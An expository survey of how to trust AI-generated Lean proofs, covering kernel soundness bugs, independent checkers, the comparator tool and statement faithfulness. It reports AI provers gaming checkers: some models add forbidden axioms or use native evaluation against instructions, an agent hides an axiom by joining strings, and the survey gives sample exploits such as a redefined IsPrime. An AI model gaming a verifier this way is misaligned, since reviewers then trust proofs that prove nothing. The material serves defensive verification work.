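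Kumar's disproof lasted three days and hardly refutes Paulson's observation. After the Collatz case, Paulson wrote in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he was not gloating, because people had found soundness bugs in Isabelle too and might find another the next day. But his observation dates from a time when nearly everyone who used a proof assistant wanted a correct proof. It is weak evidence about proofs from systems that can search for any way to get a proof accepted, and Adams's contractors are a closer comparison.

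Given the earlier record, the 2026 finds are also not good evidence that kernels have become worse. Affected versions of Lean had been in use for years. By 2026, a person with a strong model could search a kernel for mistakes much faster than before, and the developers could use the same models to find and fix them.

### The proposal to restrict metaprogramming

Someone in the discussion suggested that Lean remove or restrict metaprogramming, because the Collatz exploit could not have been written without a metaprogram. A restriction would have blocked every 2026 exploit in the table for a reviewer who accepts only source code, and most mathematical proofs don't need new metaprograms.

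De Moura calls the idea misguided because the elaborator is untrusted by design, so soundness cannot depend on it never building a bad term. An attacker who cannot use a metaprogram could still bypass the elaborator by writing Lean's compiled files directly or modifying the program's memory. He thinks the kernel must reject every ill-typed declaration by itself, in its own process. He considers this separation one of the main advantages of proof terms, because another program can check a finished term.

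His argument about soundness is convincing. Removing metaprogramming would not have added the check missing from the kernel, so anyone able to supply a compiled file could still have exploited the gap. Rocq's recent bugs also support his argument, since they needed no plugin. Lean would also lose a lot without metaprogramming, because its tactics are metaprograms and Mathlib adds many more.

His view is compatible with a narrower rule, in which a project forbids AI agents to write new metaprograms but allows the tactics already in Lean and Mathlib. This rule gives reviewers less code to read and stops some attacks on the machine that builds the proof, but the project still needs a correct kernel.

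## Smaller, independent and verified kernels

The claim that a kernel never accepts a wrong proof is a Π₁ statement. One accepted wrong proof would refute it, but no amount of testing can confirm it. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* lists three ways to support the claim: keep the kernel small enough for people to check, check each proof again with an independent program, or prove the kernel correct in a further theory.

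### Theorems as an abstract type

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, prefers a small kernel. In Machine Logic he defends a design that Robin Milner developed in the 1970s for a system called LCF, which the HOL family still uses. Milner created the programming language ML for this purpose. In ML, a kernel can offer a type of theorems while hiding how it represents them:

```sml
signature KERNEL = sig
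  type thm
  val assume : term -> thm
  val modusPonens : thm -> thm -> thm
  (* ... and the other rules of inference *)
end
```

Code outside the kernel can use only what this list contains. The function `assume` takes a formula A and returns the theorem that A follows from A. The function `modusPonens` takes the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B", or raises an error if its inputs do not have these forms. ML's type checker rejects outside code that tries to build a `thm` in any other way, so every theorem that a tactic returns came from these rules.

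The kernel checks each step as it happens, so the system doesn't have to keep a record of the steps. Paulson concludes that stored proof terms, which he calls proof objects, are unnecessary.

### Deriving inductive types

A small kernel is useful only if authors can still define lists, trees and recursive functions. In HOL systems, ordinary code outside the kernel constructs these from simpler notions. Paulson outlines the method for inductive definitions, which works as follows for the even numbers. Let F be the operation that takes a set S of natural numbers and returns

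F(S) = {0} ∪ {n + 2 : n ∈ S}.

A set S is closed if it contains F(S), and E is the intersection of all closed sets. F is monotone, since a larger S gives a larger F(S). E is part of every closed set S, so F(E) is part of F(S), which is part of S. Because this holds for every closed S, F(E) is part of E. E therefore contains 0, and it contains n + 2 whenever it contains n. Induction also follows, because if a property holds for 0 and passes from n to n + 2, the numbers with that property form a closed set, which includes all of E.

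In a HOL system, every step in constructing an inductive type is an ordinary proof, and the kernel gains no new rule. If someone tries to define the type `Bad`, whose constructor takes a function from `Bad` to `False`, the proof of monotonicity fails because a larger set does not have more functions to `False`. Lean's kernel needs a correct positivity check to reject `Bad`, whereas a mistake in the corresponding HOL code normally leads to a failed proof.

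Recursive functions take more work, because the system also has to prove by induction that the function exists. Paulson compares the two approaches, assuming what one wants and deriving it, to Bertrand Russell's contrast between theft and honest toil. In the 1980s he derived a large class of recursive functions within an early dependent type theory, the kind of logic that Lean and Rocq use, without adding recursion to the theory. A later paper mistakenly cited him for having added it.

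Paulson is not sure why dependent type theories build so much in, but supposes the reason is technical. Part of the reason is probably that they rely on computation. `Vector α 3` is the type of arrays with three entries, and Lean accepts a member of `Vector α (2 + 1)` where it expects a member of `Vector α 3` because the kernel computes that 2 + 1 is 3. If addition came from a construction like the one for E, 2 + 1 = 3 would normally be a theorem instead of a computation, and authors would have to convert between the two types by hand.

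Past bugs support Paulson's criticism. The largest group on Coq's list concerns equality by computation, and nested inductive types caused the Collatz bug. The criticism applies more strongly to Rocq than to Lean, since Lean's elaborator already removes recursive functions before they reach the kernel. Joachim Breitner's project lean-inductive-models goes further, taking steps toward translating Lean's inductive types into simpler declarations that a kernel for a simpler theory could check.

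For AI-written proofs, the LCF design has a drawback that Paulson does not discuss. Rechecking a proof usually means rerunning its script, a program that runs in the same process as the kernel. Mark Adams's methods for getting around HOL Light's kernel exploited this. A reviewer can run the script in a sandbox to limit the damage, but still has to trust the process that reports the result. A finished proof term is plain data, so another program can check it without running any of the author's code.

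### Checking the exported proof

Lean can export a development's declarations to a file for a separate program to check. This program has to do the same work as Lean's kernel, although *Type Checking in Lean 4* lists support for built-in numbers and strings as optional. It doesn't need the elaborator or any tactics, so one person can write it.

Lean's developers use nanoda, Chris Bailey's checker in Rust, more than any other checker to double-check proofs. It can use several threads, and users can choose which axioms it permits. After the Collatz case, de Moura reported that the public website for Lean's comparator runs nanoda by default and that the developers follow its updates daily. Carneiro wrote another checker, lean4lean, in Lean itself. In his 2024 paper, he describes it as the first complete checker for Lean 4 apart from the official C++ kernel and reports that it was 20 to 50% slower.

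The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site, runs such programs on the same files. It had five checkers in February 2026, according to a post by Breitner in the Zulip Chat Archive, and 36 by late November. Their languages include Haskell, COBOL and TeX. The Arena gives each checker 97 invalid proofs, which it should reject, and 150 valid ones, the largest of which is a 5.9-gigabyte export of Mathlib. A checker may decline a test that uses a feature it does not support, and the Arena counts crashes and timeouts as declined too. These are some of the results:

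| Checker | Language | Invalid: rejected / accepted / declined | Valid: accepted / rejected / declined | Minutes for Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official, Lean 4.35.0 | C++ | 97 / 0 / 0 | 150 / 0 / 0 | 33.7 |
| nanoda | Rust | 97 / 0 / 0 | 148 / 0 / 2 | 16.0 |
| lean4lean | Lean | 97 / 0 / 0 | 143 / 7 / 0 | 40.3 |
| con-leche | Lean | 94 / 0 / 3 | 144 / 0 / 6 | 17.0 |
| con-ron | Rust | 94 / 0 / 3 | 144 / 0 / 6 | 9.6 |
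| nano-lean | Rust | 97 / 0 / 0 | 150 / 0 / 0 | 1.1 |
| vow-lean-kernel | Vow | 84 / 2 / 11 | 116 / 1 / 33 | Not finished |

The Arena calculates the times from instruction counts, so they do not depend on the machine's speed. For an audit, the most important number is how many invalid proofs a checker accepts. Nine of the 36 checkers accepted at least one. If a checker rejects a valid proof, as lean4lean did seven times, someone has to find out why, but no false theorem is accepted.

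A perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks because the tests are public and many come from known bugs, so a developer can keep correcting a checker until it passes them all. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"*, the site also cannot distinguish nanoda's rejections from its other failures, so it reports both as rejections. A crash on an invalid proof would therefore count as a success.

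The Arena also has about 30 corner cases with no expected answer, because they have no known effect on soundness. The checkers often disagree on them. Several involve the rule that equates a structure with the bundle of its components. The official kernel applies this rule in fewer situations than some other checkers do.

### Paulson's objection to second checkers

On July 30, 2026, two days after the Collatz bug report, Paulson wrote that he knew of no case of an independent checker catching a soundness error that a kernel had missed. Nanoda had also accepted the Collatz proof. Paulson compared storing proof objects to towing a spare car on every journey, only to find after a breakdown that the spare doesn't work either.

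De Moura reports that nanoda caught all the kernel mistakes found with OpenAI's help. This does not contradict Paulson, because Daniel Selsam and his AI system had discovered the mistakes first. But if someone had used one of these mistakes in a supposed proof, a reviewer who ran nanoda would have seen the proof fail. A reviewer with the current version of nanoda would also have caught the Collatz proof.

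The missing universe constraints that Enrico Tassi found with coqchk are closer to what Paulson asked for. But the library Tassi was checking was written in good faith, and coqchk was not fully independent because it was developed from Coq's own kernel.

Paulson is right that independent checkers had caught very little before 2026, but this may be because almost nobody was submitting false proofs. Running an independent checker also takes less time than his comparison to a spare car suggests, at least for Lean, where the fastest checker in the Arena checks all of Mathlib in about a minute.

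### The arithmetic of independence

Suppose that each of two kernels wrongly accepts one bad proof in a thousand. The chance that both accept a given bad proof is

P(both) = P(first) × P(second, given that the first did).

If their errors are unrelated, the second factor is still 1/1,000, and the result is one in a million. But if half of the bad proofs that get past the first kernel also get past the second, the result is one in 2,000, so the second kernel only halves the risk.

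Shared code is one reason checkers make related errors. Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel in the Collatz case because Carneiro had ported its treatment of inductive types from that kernel. For bad proofs that exploit the ported code, the second factor is close to 1. Some other checkers share code with nanoda. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes an experimental copy of nanoda with a shortcut for comparing proofs. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* describes a program written from scratch that also works out some of the rules for recursors itself, instead of relying on the values in the export file.

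Two kernels that share no code can still fail on the same inputs, because some parts of type theory are hard for everyone to implement. Suppose that 1% of bad proofs are difficult, and that each kernel accepts one in ten of these and none of the others. Each kernel's overall error rate is still one in a thousand. Even if the kernels' errors on difficult proofs are independent, the chance that both accept a bad proof is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. This is a hundred times higher than the one in a million obtained by multiplying their overall error rates.

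The Arena's results fit this pattern. Of the 97 invalid proofs, vow-lean-kernel (written in Vow) accepts two, lazylean (C++) accepts three and metalean-fast (Lean) accepts five. If their errors were unrelated, we would expect all three to accept the same invalid proof in about 0.003 tests, or 97 × (2/97) × (3/97) × (5/97). But all three accept the test `rec-rule-proof-irrel-nested`, as do three other checkers. All five of metalean-fast's errors concern nested inductive types.

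New checkers may also share errors if the same few AI models write many of them, because models with common training may misread the same rules. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* reports that AI agents running Claude Code did all the work on that kernel. The Arena's results do not yet show whether AI-written checkers share errors.

All these calculations assume that bad proofs arrive at random. An adversary chooses which proof to submit, so the error rates hardly matter. If the adversary can find one file that both kernels wrongly accept, that file will pass every time. The Collatz proof, for example, exploited unrelated bugs in two kernels at once. An AI agent can exploit such bugs. According to *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, an OpenAI agent turned one of the soundness bugs fixed in Lean 4.34.0 into two different proofs of `False`.

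Running another kernel still makes the adversary's task harder, because a single file must then trigger an exploitable bug in every kernel the reviewer runs. De Moura draws this conclusion from the Collatz case but notes that it holds only if users keep every checker up to date. He adds in a set of slides that disagreement between kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. A few checkers with different designs are probably more useful to a reviewer than a dozen related ones.

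### What a verified kernel guarantees

A proof that a kernel is correct can have two parts. One shows that the kernel accepts a proof only if the rules of its logic allow it. The other shows that those rules do not allow a proof of `False`. The first part would have ruled out the Collatz bug, but it would not rule out a flaw in the logic.

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent logic like HOL Light's cannot prove its own consistency. Anyone who wants to prove it has to work in a stronger theory, add an assumption, or cover only a weaker part of the logic. John Harrison took the last two approaches for HOL Light in 2006. In HOL Light itself, he proved that its logic is consistent when the axiom that an infinite set exists is left out. To cover the full logic, he had to add an axiom that provides a larger universe of sets.

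Candle, which Paulson calls the ultimate choice for soundness, is a verified version of HOL Light. Ramana Kumar, who published the Collatz "disproof", co-wrote it. A proof in another proof assistant, HOL4, guarantees that every theorem Candle's machine code produces is valid in higher-order logic. The guarantee extends to machine code because Candle is written in CakeML, a version of ML with a verified compiler. The result assumes a set theory large enough to interpret higher-order logic and an accurate model of the hardware, and it relies on HOL4 having checked the proof correctly.

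MetaRocq (formerly MetaCoq) describes the core of Rocq's type theory in Rocq and proves that a type checker for it is correct. The proof assumes that every computation in the theory eventually stops. If Rocq is consistent, it cannot prove this assumption about itself, because the assumption implies Rocq's consistency. The proof also treats the termination check on recursive functions as a separate component and assumes that it has certain properties. The theorem therefore does not rule out bugs in that check, such as those Tristan Stérin found in 2026.

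In Lean4lean, Carneiro describes Lean's type theory in Lean, proves theorems about it, and uses them to show that parts of the checker are correct. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* compares this theory to MetaCoq's. In August 2026, de Moura wrote that the consistency proof did not yet cover inductive types, the part of the kernel that had the Collatz bug. He expected that anyone who tried to finish the verification would have found the bug, because they could not have completed the proof.

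The Lean Language Reference describes lean4lean as partially verified and uses "verified" without qualification only for two other kernels that now come with Lean, con-leche (written in Lean) and con-ron (written in Rust). The manual does not state what their authors proved, so a reviewer cannot tell from the label whether the proofs cover consistency, or how they apply to con-ron's Rust code. The manual still lists the soundness of Lean's logic as an assumption, so "verified" does not guarantee that Lean is consistent.

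In the Arena, neither kernel accepted an invalid proof or rejected a valid one, but they declined a few of each. Both can check all of Mathlib. One of the Arena's valid tests is a 669-megabyte export named con-leche, which may well be that kernel's own development. Con-leche accepts it, but that is weak evidence by itself, because a faulty kernel could also accept a faulty proof of its own correctness. The official kernel and nanoda accept the file too, which is more reassuring.

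The correctness proof for a verified kernel written in Lean is about the logical definitions of the kernel's functions, but the computer runs the code that Lean's compiler produced from them. The Trail of Bits "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem exploited a difference between the two. Candle closes this gap with its verified compiler. A reviewer of a Lean proof can reduce the risk by also checking it with a kernel written in another language, such as nanoda, which does not depend on Lean's compiler.

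### A wager on the next false proof

In 2026 a researcher who works with formal methods and has a background in cybersecurity bet $256 that these defences would fail. The other party to the bet writes and reviews metaprograms at the Mathlib Initiative. The researcher wins if, within a year, someone publishes a flawed AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator, and the flaw takes at least 48 hours to find even though at least two experienced Lean programmers have examined and discussed the proof. The flaw may be a bug in Lean or a subtle mistake in the statement. The loser will pay a charity of the winner's choice.

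The researcher expects AI companies to train models heavily on formal proof, because a computer can score the results. Such training often produces models that cheat, and he sees no reason for Lean to be an exception. He also thinks nobody can guarantee the security of a large system, since past attacks have exploited even the physics of memory chips.

His opponent agrees with most of this. He expects more soundness bugs and expects AI systems to exploit them. But he thinks experts will find the flaw quickly once they look. They can load the exported declarations into a fresh copy of Lean without running any of the author's code, and inspect them in many ways. One simple test is to write each declaration out as source code and submit it again. The faulty declaration in the Collatz proof fails this test, because the elaborator reports the error that the kernel missed. An exploit would have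 to look normal in every such test, and he thinks most exploits are too fragile for that.

His case is strongest for small exploits, as he recognizes. He worries about a flaw hidden in a very large development, now that AI systems can write 100 million lines of code. He also admits that he has thought less about mistakes in the trusted statement, which would count for the other side. The Collatz "disproof" took three days to become a bug report, even though many people doubted its conclusion from the start. A false proof of something mathematicians already believe would attract less suspicion, so the researcher seems to have a real chance of winning the bet.

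## Checking an untrusted proof against a trusted statement

A kernel checks that a proof term proves the statement stored with it. But the submitter also controls that statement, the definitions it uses and any code that runs during the build. A file can therefore compile without `sorry` and look like a proof of the right theorem while proving a slightly different one. To rule this out, someone other than the submitter has to write the statement, and a program has to compare the submission with it.

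### Why AI provers need stronger checks

Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, gives a two-line file that makes the plus sign mean multiplication and then proves 1 + 0 = 0. The instance `myLE` changed the meaning of `≤` in a similar way. Neither an axiom audit nor a second run through the kernel finds a problem with Rute's file.

A person who wants a proof has no reason to submit this file, but AI provers are often trained by reinforcement learning. The system generates many proofs, a checker scores them, and training makes the kinds that scored well more likely. If the checker has a gap, one of millions of attempts may exploit it by accident, and training then teaches the system to do it again.

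The `apply?` proofs from DeepSeek's prover are a mild case. Rute points out that they used only everyday tactics, whereas people had believed that a theorem could get past the kernel only with a metaprogram. Chris Bailey remarked in the same discussion that the model had apparently not learned to use this successful trick everywhere.

Patel (2025), in *Tool to verify a solution solves the actual problem?*, counted how many AI proofs compiled without `sorry` but failed a stricter check. Of the proofs that compiled, 31 of 234 from Claude Opus 4.5 failed, as did 2 of 92 from GPT-5.1-Codex. Most of the failures came from native evaluation, which nobody had told the models to avoid. For example, when a competition problem asked for the number of certain pairs of subsets of {1, …, 10}, the model used compiled code to count them all. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also occasionally added axioms, although its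 instructions forbade them.

### How comparator works

Comparator is the checker that Lean's developers recommend for untrusted proofs. Henrik Böving of the Lean FRO wrote it, originally to support AIMO, a series of mathematics competitions for AI models.

Whoever sets the problem writes a challenge file, which states the theorems to be proved and has `sorry` in place of each proof. It also contains any definitions that the statements need and Mathlib lacks. The submitter supplies a solution file with the same theorems and real proofs, and may add lemmas, definitions and tactics. A short configuration file lists the theorems to compare and the permitted axioms. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's page in Lean's package index, the check then proceeds as follows:

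1. **Build.** Comparator compiles both files in a sandbox, where the operating system limits what a program can do. Code in the sandbox can read the disk, but it can write to little besides the project's build folder. Any metaprograms in the solution run here, and comparator decides on its verdict outside.
2. **Export.** A separate program, also in a sandbox, turns each compiled file into a plain list of declarations. Compiled Lean files contain memory addresses that Lean follows without checking, so a forged file could take over a program that loads it. Comparator therefore reads only the exported list.
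3. **Compare the statements.** For each listed theorem, comparator checks that the two statements are identical. It does the same for every definition used in the statement, every definition used in those, and so on. It always includes the basic declarations that the kernel treats specially, so a submission cannot bring its own version of them.
4. **Compare the axioms.** Comparator rejects the solution if a listed theorem depends on an axiom that is not on the permitted list.
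5. **Replay the proof.** The kernel checks the exported declarations from the beginning. With the option `--paranoid`, several independently written kernels check them.

Most of the effort goes into the first two steps. Böving said in *FRO's new verifier* (Rute, 2025) that the checking logic, excluding these safeguards, took 176 lines of code.

### A changed definition

Suppose the challenge is to prove that there is a prime number above every n, which Euclid did over two thousand years ago:

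```lean
-- Challenge.lean
def IsPrime (p : Nat) : Prop :=
  1 < p ∧ ∀ d, d ∣ p → d = 1 ∨ d = p

theorem prime_above (n : Nat) : ∃ p, n < p ∧ IsPrime p := sorry
```

Someone submits this solution:

```lean
-- Solution.lean
def IsPrime (p : Nat) : Prop :=
  1 < p ∨ ∀ d, d ∣ p → d = 1 ∨ d = p

theorem prime_above (n : Nat) : ∃ p, n < p ∧ IsPrime p :=
  ⟨n + 2, by omega, Or.inl (by omega)⟩
```

The text of the theorem statement is identical in both files. The definition differs by one symbol, with "or" in place of "and" after `1 < p`. Every number above 1 now counts as prime, so the proof can use n + 2. The solution compiles, and its proof is valid for the changed definition.

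Comparator finds that the two versions of `prime_above` have the same statement. It then compares the definitions of the names in that statement. One definition of `IsPrime` has an "and" where the other has an "or", so Comparator rejects the solution.

A submitter could leave the original definition alone and add a second one under another name. *AXLE* has an example in which the submitter defines a new `sqrt`, makes it the default meaning of the word, and proves `sqrt 4 = 4`. The source text again looks right, but the elaborated statement contains `hack.sqrt` instead of the library's square root, so the statements do not match. Rute's plus sign also fails the check, because the elaborated statement includes the instance that gives the sign its meaning.

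### Other checks and their users

Three simpler methods are also in use. The simplest is to scan the source text for words such as `sorry` and `axiom`. Lean's developers also provide lean4checker, which sends the stored declarations through the kernel again. It has been part of Lean since version 4.28, under the name leanchecker. SafeVerify, by a developer who posts as GasStationManager, is older than comparator and also compares a submission with a target file. This is what each method detects by itself:

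| Problem in the submission | Text scan | lean4checker | SafeVerify | Comparator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra axiom | If the word is visible | No | Yes | Yes |
| Changed statement or definition | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unchecked declaration in the submitted file | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unchecked declaration in an imported file | No | With `--fresh` | No | Yes |

A text scan is easy to defeat because Lean code can generate other Lean code. *AXLE* reports that an AI agent working on the Banach–Stone theorem, in a benchmark by the company Math Inc, joined the strings "ax" and "iom" during the build and used the result to declare an axiom, so a search for the whole word would have found nothing. Scanning is still useful when the submission is a program that someone will run. Reservoir's *SafeVerify* recommends searching for the attributes that substitute compiled code for a definition,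 because they are hard to detect in the compiled file.

lean4checker catches metaprograms that insert unchecked declarations, and The Lean Language Reference recommends running it routinely on every project. But it has no target statement. Rute notes that it would not have been enough for the DeepSeek proofs, because it does not check that the stored file contains the theorem at all. An empty file would pass.

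SafeVerify checks a submission against a target, but it does not recheck imported files, and users must compile the submission in their own sandbox. Both SafeVerify and lean4checker load compiled files directly, so a forged file might compromise them.

Benchmarks are the main users of the stricter tools. PutnamBench's leaderboard has used SafeVerify for some submissions, and a marketplace that pays bounties for proofs also uses it. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus project used SafeVerify for its results on open problems. Lean's public leaderboard for formalization accepts any solution that passes comparator. In *Does anyone use Comparator?* (Rute, 2025), Thomas Zhu said that the Seed-Prover team had used neither tool. The team instead checked for errors, `sorry` warnings and extra axioms, and for final results it also compared the proved statement with the original.

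*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a stricter arrangement for a benchmark of 68 open problems. The AI agent works in one container, an isolated environment with its own files, and comparator runs in another. Neither has internet access. The agent may change anything in its own container, including its copies of Lean and Mathlib, but only the source text of its solution passes to comparator's container.

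Epoch AI, the research group behind that benchmark, has also compared the two tools on the same proofs. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) used SafeVerify to score models on 492 conjectures about integer sequences, and credited Claude Opus 4.8 with 147 solutions. Checking with Comparator changed the total only slightly, to 144. Comparator rejected the solutions to five conjectures whose formal statements had an unusual defect, and accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected for lack of computing resources.

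### Difficulties in practice

These tools sometimes reject legitimate proofs, which wastes time but does not let a false claim through. Comparator requires the elaborated statements to be identical, not just equal by computation. Eric Wieser pointed out in Patel's thread that the same source text can produce different terms in different files, because Lean reuses automatically generated declarations whose names vary. Seed-Prover's comparison allowed statements that were equal by computation, but it still rejected a few proofs in which an extra line at the top of the file had changed how Lean interpreted the statement. The team inspected these proofs by hand and found no cheating. In a test of 1,000 real requests, *AXLE* found seven that SafeVerify rejected only because the names of private helper lemmas include the name of their file.

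Some users also had trouble with the rule against compiling the solution before the check, which exists because a metaprogram in the solution could edit the challenge file. Boris Alexeev, who has worked on Erdős problems with AI, objected that he compiles his solutions constantly while writing them. Rute answered that authors can compile as much as they like if the challenge file is stored somewhere safe and the final check runs on a fresh machine.

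Problems that ask for an answer as well as a proof are harder to handle. The challenge file can leave a definition blank for the submitter to fill in, and comparator then checks only its name, its type, its axioms and a few technical properties. Reservoir's page on comparator shows how this can go wrong:

```lean
def ChallengeSolution : Prop := sorry
theorem challenge : RiemannHypothesis ↔ ChallengeSolution := sorry
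```

The intended answer is `True` or `False`, but a submitter can make the theorem trivial by defining `ChallengeSolution` as `RiemannHypothesis`. No type rule prevents this, so a person or another program has to judge every such answer. SafeVerify also has a loophole that lets the submitter change a finished definition in the target file if that definition refers to a blank one.

Adamczewski and Bloom avoid blank definitions by accepting only a proof of a fixed statement or of its negation. One of their problems asks how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, so the benchmark has a separate conjecture for each number.

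Checking speed matters most in training. Böving reported in 2025 that one Erdős proof took 20 seconds to check, which he considered too slow for training. In the *AXLE* test, the median checking time was 96 seconds for comparator, 10 seconds for SafeVerify and about one second for AXLE's own checker, which does not replay the proof. Comparator also failed to finish 62 requests within ten minutes.

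Users asked Böving for a faster mode that would take Mathlib's proofs for granted. He was reluctant, because saying that a proof had passed the official tool would then no longer have one clear meaning. Rute agreed that the official tool should be the final check, but warned that without a fast and reasonably strict alternative, developers would unknowingly train models to exploit Lean's weaknesses. Both concerns are reasonable, and a project can address them by using a fast checker during training and comparator for any result it announces. AXLE's checker agreed with comparator on all 938 requests that comparator finished, but these came from ordinary customers, who had little reason to attack the checker.

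Very large proofs can be checked, though slowly. The Lean and Mathlib communities took about a day to verify the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They ran several kernels on an export of the proof, separately from any code in the source files.

### What a pass leaves to trust

The Lean Language Reference lists the assumptions that remain after a proof has passed comparator:

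- Lean's logic is sound.
- Comparator itself works correctly.
- The sandbox is secure.
- No single bug affects all the kernels used.
- The challenge file contains no human error or misleading presentation.
- The user has met comparator's requirements, for example by trusting only the right imports.

Some of these assumptions have failed. Two of the 2026 kernel bugs affected comparator users who ran only the official kernel. Reservoir's page gives users a command to guard against a flaw in the sandbox program. A later version of Linux was due to fix that flaw.

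More engineering can reduce most of the risks on the list. A reviewer can add a kernel, move the check to a separate machine, or have someone write a second comparator. None of these steps can catch a mistake in the challenge file, because comparator uses that file as its standard of correctness. The intended theorem exists only in people's heads and in ordinary mathematical prose, and no kernel can compare a formal statement with either.

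If the person who wrote the challenge about primes had typed "or" by mistake, Comparator would accept the worthless solution above. It would also reject a real proof of Euclid's theorem that used the correct definition, because the definitions would not match.

Rute expects mistakes in challenge files to be common, and many proofs arrive without a challenge file because nobody wrote down the statement in advance. Böving calls it an easy trap to have a program extract the challenge from the finished solution, because the statement then comes from the same untrusted source as the proof. A tricky definition would appear in both files and match. Extraction still helps if a person reads the result carefully, since the extracted file may be one page long when the proof runs to thousands. For a theorem that is easy to state, Rute suggests a better method, in which someone who has not relied on the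 submission writes the statement again and the submitter uses the existing proof to prove the new version. Judging whether that statement is the right one is a separate problem that requires mathematical knowledge.

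## Whether a formal statement says what is claimed

A formal statement is faithful if it has the same meaning as the informal one. A kernel cannot read the informal statement, so a person or a program that reads prose has to compare the two.

A sentence can also have several faithful versions, since two mathematicians may formalize the same idea differently in Lean. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, therefore call a version faithful if Lean can prove it equivalent to nearly every version that competent mathematicians would accept. This definition is too broad for theorems. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, imagine a translator that turns "there are infinitely many odd numbers" into "there are infinitely many primes". Lean can prove both statements, so it can also prove that each implies the other, without using the premise.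 The definition would therefore count the statement about primes as a faithful version of the one about odd numbers, although it makes a different claim.

### Five common mistakes

Lean accepts statements that contain any of the following mistakes. The first is a set of hypotheses that nothing satisfies, which makes the theorem vacuous. Lecture notes for a course in Hanoi, VIASM (2026), illustrate this with a bad version of "every prime above 2 is odd", adapted here:

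```lean
theorem odd_of_prime (q : ℕ) (h4 : q = 4) (hq : q.Prime) : Odd q := by
  rw [h4] at hq
  exact absurd hq (by norm_num)
```

No prime equals 4, so the proof never has to show that anything is odd.

An author can also leave out a hypothesis or add one. Suppose the intended theorem is that a ≤ b and 0 ≤ c imply ac ≤ bc. Without the condition on c, the statement is false for a = 0, b = 1 and c = −1. With the extra condition b = 0, the theorem is true but covers only a small part of the claim. Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, found restrictions of this kind in their own AI-written version of a textbook. One theorem in the book holds for matrices of every size n, but the AI agent proved seven separate theorems for n = 1 to 7.

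A formal statement may have its quantifiers in the wrong order, which can change its meaning. For example, swapping the quantifiers in the true statement "every number has a larger number" gives the false statement "some number is larger than every number". *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) describes a related error in a theorem about complex functions. The theorem requires a function to send every loop to a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing 0. The AI version required only that, for each loop, some shrinkable loop exist at the right place. A loop that stays at one point always qualifies, so the condition excluded no functions.

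Default values can determine whether a formal statement holds in an edge case. One textbook statement in the same study is that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The book assumes that the matrices have inverses. Mathlib sets the inverse of a matrix that has none to 0, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets both conditions, and the AI version is false. One of the three human reviewers still gave it 10 out of 10, while the others gave it 5 and 2.

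Finally, a definition may have the name of a familiar notion and a different meaning. A perfect number equals the sum of its divisors other than itself, as in 6 = 1 + 2 + 3. Here is a near miss:

```lean
def IsPerfect (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∑ d ∈ n.divisors, d = n
```

Suppose a formal statement defines a number n as perfect if the sum of `n.divisors` equals n. In Mathlib, `n.divisors` includes n itself, so the sum is at least n + 1 for every n above 1. An AI system could then prove in a few lines that no odd number above 1 is "perfect". The proof would not answer the centuries-old question of whether odd perfect numbers exist, because the usual definition leaves n out of the sum. Terence Tao warned in a post about AI-generated proofs that subtle errors in a formal statement can let someone prove a claim on a technicality. He considers the risk greater if an AI system also wrote the statement.

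### One flawed definition and six tests

A sequence of real numbers is bounded if a single number C is at least as large as the absolute value of every term. The next definition has the quantifiers in the wrong order:

```lean
def SeqBounded (s : ℕ → ℝ) : Prop := ∀ n, ∃ C, |s n| ≤ C

theorem bounded_of_convergent (s : ℕ → ℝ) (L : ℝ)
    (h : Filter.Tendsto s Filter.atTop (nhds L)) : SeqBounded s :=
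  fun n => ⟨|s n|, le_rfl⟩
```

Here C may depend on n, so every sequence counts as bounded, although the theorem looks like the standard result that every convergent sequence is bounded. The proof takes C = |s n| and never uses `h`, the hypothesis that the sequence converges to L. An unused hypothesis is a warning sign that is easy to check for.

A reviewer has six further tests:

| Test | What a success shows | Result for this example | Caught? |
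|---|---|---|---|
| Exhibit an object that satisfies the hypotheses | The theorem is not vacuous | 0, 0, 0, … converges | No |
| Prove `False` from the hypotheses | The theorem is vacuous | Impossible, because of the sequence above | No |
| Prove the negation of the theorem | The formal statement is false | Impossible, because the theorem is true | No |
| Prove textbook facts about the definition | The definition has those properties | The fact that 0, 1, 2, 3, … is not bounded fails | Yes |
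| Prove the definition equivalent to an independently written one | The two agree on every input | They disagree on 0, 1, 2, 3, … | Yes |
| Translate the code back into prose | A person can compare two texts | "For each n there is a C, which may depend on n" | If the reader notices |

The result of the negation test depends on where the definition occurs. A definition that admits too much makes a theorem too weak if it is in the conclusion and too strong if it is in the hypotheses. For example, another standard theorem is that every bounded sequence has a convergent subsequence. With `SeqBounded` as the hypothesis, the statement is false, because 0, 1, 2, 3, … satisfies `SeqBounded` but has no convergent subsequence. An AI prover would probably find this disproof quickly.

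Checking a definition against textbook facts can show that it is too broad only if some of those facts are about things that should not satisfy it. "Every constant sequence is bounded" would still hold if the definition of "bounded" were too broad, as would any other fact saying that something is bounded. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a large open collection of problems stated in Lean, started by Google DeepMind, which asks contributors to supply textbook facts with each new definition. The collection has 2,144 test statements and 608 statements of basic theory, which together make up over a third of it.

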